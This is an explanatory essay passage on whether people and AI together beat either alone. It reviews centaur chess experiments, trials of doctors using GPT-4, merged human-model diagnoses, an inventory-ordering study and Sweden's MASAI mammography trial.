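A centaur might have stayed ahead for longer if it had chosen better between the human's move and the machine's. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested this in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) with two neural networks. Maia learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur, while Leela learned only by playing against itself. When their moves differed, a "manager" picked one. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and the table shows its average score per game when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

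| Who chose the moves | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine, at its best setting | 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 0.80 |

The trained network saw the position but not the two suggested moves, so it had to learn which player to rely on in each position, much as a learning-to-defer system does. It was a better manager than a chess engine that would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the engine managed poorly because it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game.

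They then used stronger versions of Leela and a stronger opponent. At the first step up, the team still beat Leela alone under either manager. At the next two steps, neither the engine nor the trained network could find enough good moves from Maia to make the team better than Leela alone.

The oracle still made considerable gains in these unequal teams, which Shoresh and Loewenstein take as a sign of unused potential. But it chose between moves by playing out the game after each one, knowing exactly how the opponent would reply. With that foresight, a second suggestion could be useful even from a player with no special insight, so the result does not show that the stronger versions of Leela lacked any human knowledge. The oracle also rarely chose the weaker player's move, so a real manager would have to spot a few important exceptions among many positions.

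### Doctors with language models

Doctors using a language model face a similar problem when the model is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

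Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval for that last difference is wide, running from 2 to 30 points. The comparison also favours the model somewhat, because the researchers wrote its prompts carefully and the doctors had no training in using it. But doctors in an ordinary clinic may not be trained either.

A second trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, such as which test to order or whether to start a treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on the model's own answers.

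### Merging the diagnoses instead

In both trials the doctor decided what to do with the model's answer. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues instead combined the answers by calculation, in a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. They used more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses, which medical professionals and five language models had tried to diagnose. From these attempts, over 40,000 in all, they simulated groups of people, groups of models and mixed groups.

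On average, groups of models did better than 85% of the individual human diagnosticians. Even so, adding people to a group of models made it more accurate, and so did adding a single model to a group of people. The best groups had several of each. Mixed groups therefore also passed Steyvers and colleagues' stricter test of beating both all-human and all-machine groups.

To merge free-text answers, a program must first recognise when two of them mean the same thing. Zöller and colleagues used SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that lists "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same condition. A simple scoring rule can then work. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung, and each member of a group lists possible diagnoses in order. A diagnosis gets 1 point for each first place and half a point for each second place.

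| | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Pneumonia | Blood clot |
| First doctor | Heart failure | Blood clot |
| Second doctor | Pleurisy | Blood clot |

The clot gets 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1, so the group is right even though nobody put the correct diagnosis first. If all three had put pneumonia first, it would have won by 3 points to 1.5. Errors can cancel out in this way, which helps explain why the benefit was greatest for open-ended questions. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

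The people and the models in this study worked from the same text, so the gain came from their making different errors rather than from anything a doctor had learned by examining the patient. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that results with written cases may not carry over to real patients. The models were from about 2024, and a stronger model would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

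### Working with a model as a separate skill

If people keep the final decision, it may matter who they are. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people answer reasoning questions with and without a language model. GPT-4o raised their scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. These gains are measured against people working alone, so they show augmentation, not complementarity.

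The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In its simplest form,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to solve problems alone and the ability to solve them with a model were separate traits. Suppose two people each have a solo ability of 0, which gives them both a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. If their abilities with the model are 1 and 2, their chances with its help are 73% and 88%. Testing them alone would not reveal that difference.

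In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, people who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the model, but no better when working alone. The model's replies were also better at moments when a user paid more attention to what the model needed, for example by supplying missing information. Centaur chess similarly rewarded a skill other than playing chess well. In the experiment, though, people who were good at solving problems alone still did best overall with the model, while weaker solvers gained the most from it.

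### Ordering stock with a model's advice

*AI Agents for Inventory Control*, published in February 2026, provides the strongest recent evidence that people advised by a language model can do better than either does alone. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants decided how much of a product to order in each period. They earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Each participant managed up to three products, each under a different arrangement. The scores below are profits on a common scale, averaged over the three products.

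| Who made the orders | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard inventory formula | 0.376 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the language model | 0.534 |

People advised by the model scored 10.2% higher than the better of the model alone and the "human alone", a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. But the "human alone" was already using the formula's advice to manage stock, so the experiment tests whether adding a language model to an existing system beats replacing the person with one.

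The gain also varied between products. The researchers estimated how much better the average person did with the model than either the person or the model did alone, whichever was better. The estimated gain was +0.048 for one product, +0.022 for another and −0.012 for the third, on which the model did especially well by itself. Only the +0.048 estimate was clearly different from zero.

They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. Nobody managed the same product twice, so the estimate compares different people's scores:

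share who gained ≥ the largest value of F(t) − G(t).

Here F(t) is the share of people for whom the better of their solo score and the model's score is at most t, and G(t) is the share who score at most t when working with the model.

This bound includes people who gained by luck as well as those who gained by skill. Suppose the model scores 50, everyone scores 40 alone, and people who work with the model change its orders at random. By chance, half of them score 55 and half score 45. At t = 50, F is 1 and G is 0.5, so by the formula at least half of people gained, although nobody added skill and the average is still 50. The average gain is therefore better evidence of added skill than the share of people who gained.

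The results also suggest what people did well. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The model sometimes failed to detect this, and participants corrected it by ordering more. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more towards autumn. The model had the same information, so these participants made better use of it rather than adding something only they knew. The paper's wider benchmark used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are their makers' lighter versions. A stronger model might detect the missing orders without help.

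### Dividing the work of reading mammograms

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the largest medical imaging trial to divide work between AI and radiologists, an AI scored mammograms for risk, and the score determined how many radiologists read each one. Usually two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

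The figures below come from Hernström and colleagues' 2025 report in *The Lancet Digital Health* and Gommers and colleagues' 2026 report in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
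| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and screening found 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, so interval cancers are an important check. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse on this measure, and it did.

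In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with the AI did better than pairs of radiologists, with far fewer readings. The trial cannot show complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone. The AI alone might have done worse than the team, just as well, or better. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas, because the same group had both.

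### Does the human contribution shrink to nothing?

Cowen expected human help to stop improving machines' work in other fields, as it had in chess. He imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans. The person adds real value for 13 years, but needs more and more time to improve on the program and eventually contributes nothing. Gwern went further and argued that anyone could have foreseen that the human half of a centaur would become a liability.

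One reader of Gwern's comment objected that chess, unlike most human work, has limited options and hides nothing from the players. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when it suited them. That is a fair criticism of them, but it does not answer the objection. People might improve on a stronger machine by making different mistakes, by having information it lacks, or by deciding what it should aim for. In chess, both sides see the whole board and the rules set the aim, so its history is mainly evidence about the first of these.

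Making different mistakes from the machine becomes less useful as the machine improves. Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the machine's errors are independent of the person's.

| Machine's accuracy | Cases out of 100 where they disagree | Person right in those cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 32 | 16 |
| 90% | 26 | 8 |
| 98% | 21.2 | 1.6 |

With the best machine, the person still catches 80% of its mistakes, but is wrong in about 12 of every 13 disagreements.

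The results from 2026 suggest that this source of gains has weakened but not disappeared. In the safety judgements described earlier, people's errors were less correlated with a model's than two models' errors were with each other. On forecasting questions, people's and models' errors were almost perfectly correlated. In the October 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI, the average team still did worse than its better member. Current models often make errors that people could correct, but most experiments give people no reliable way to find them.

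Private information, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, is a better reason to expect people to stay useful, but the advantage lasts only until someone gives the model the same information. The clinical history helped the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment partly because their AI could not read it, and a newer model could read it. People keep the advantage only when the information is hard to record or when a patient will tell it only to a person.

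The experiments with language models described here provide almost no evidence about the value of information that people have and the machine doesn't, because people and models worked from the same written cases, questions or sales records. Having such information is the advantage that should hold up best against a stronger machine, so the experiments may understate what doctors and managers can add in real work.

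The inventory experiment comes closest to testing whether people help by setting aims. The model scored 0.464 when people gave it strategic guidance every few periods, slightly below the 0.482 it scored without them. But the aim was always to maximise profit, so people were advising the model on how to reach a goal that someone else had set. When an experiment is scored on accuracy or profit, its designers have already decided what counts as a good result. People may well continue to decide how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found, even if they can no longer improve the reading of a single mammogram.
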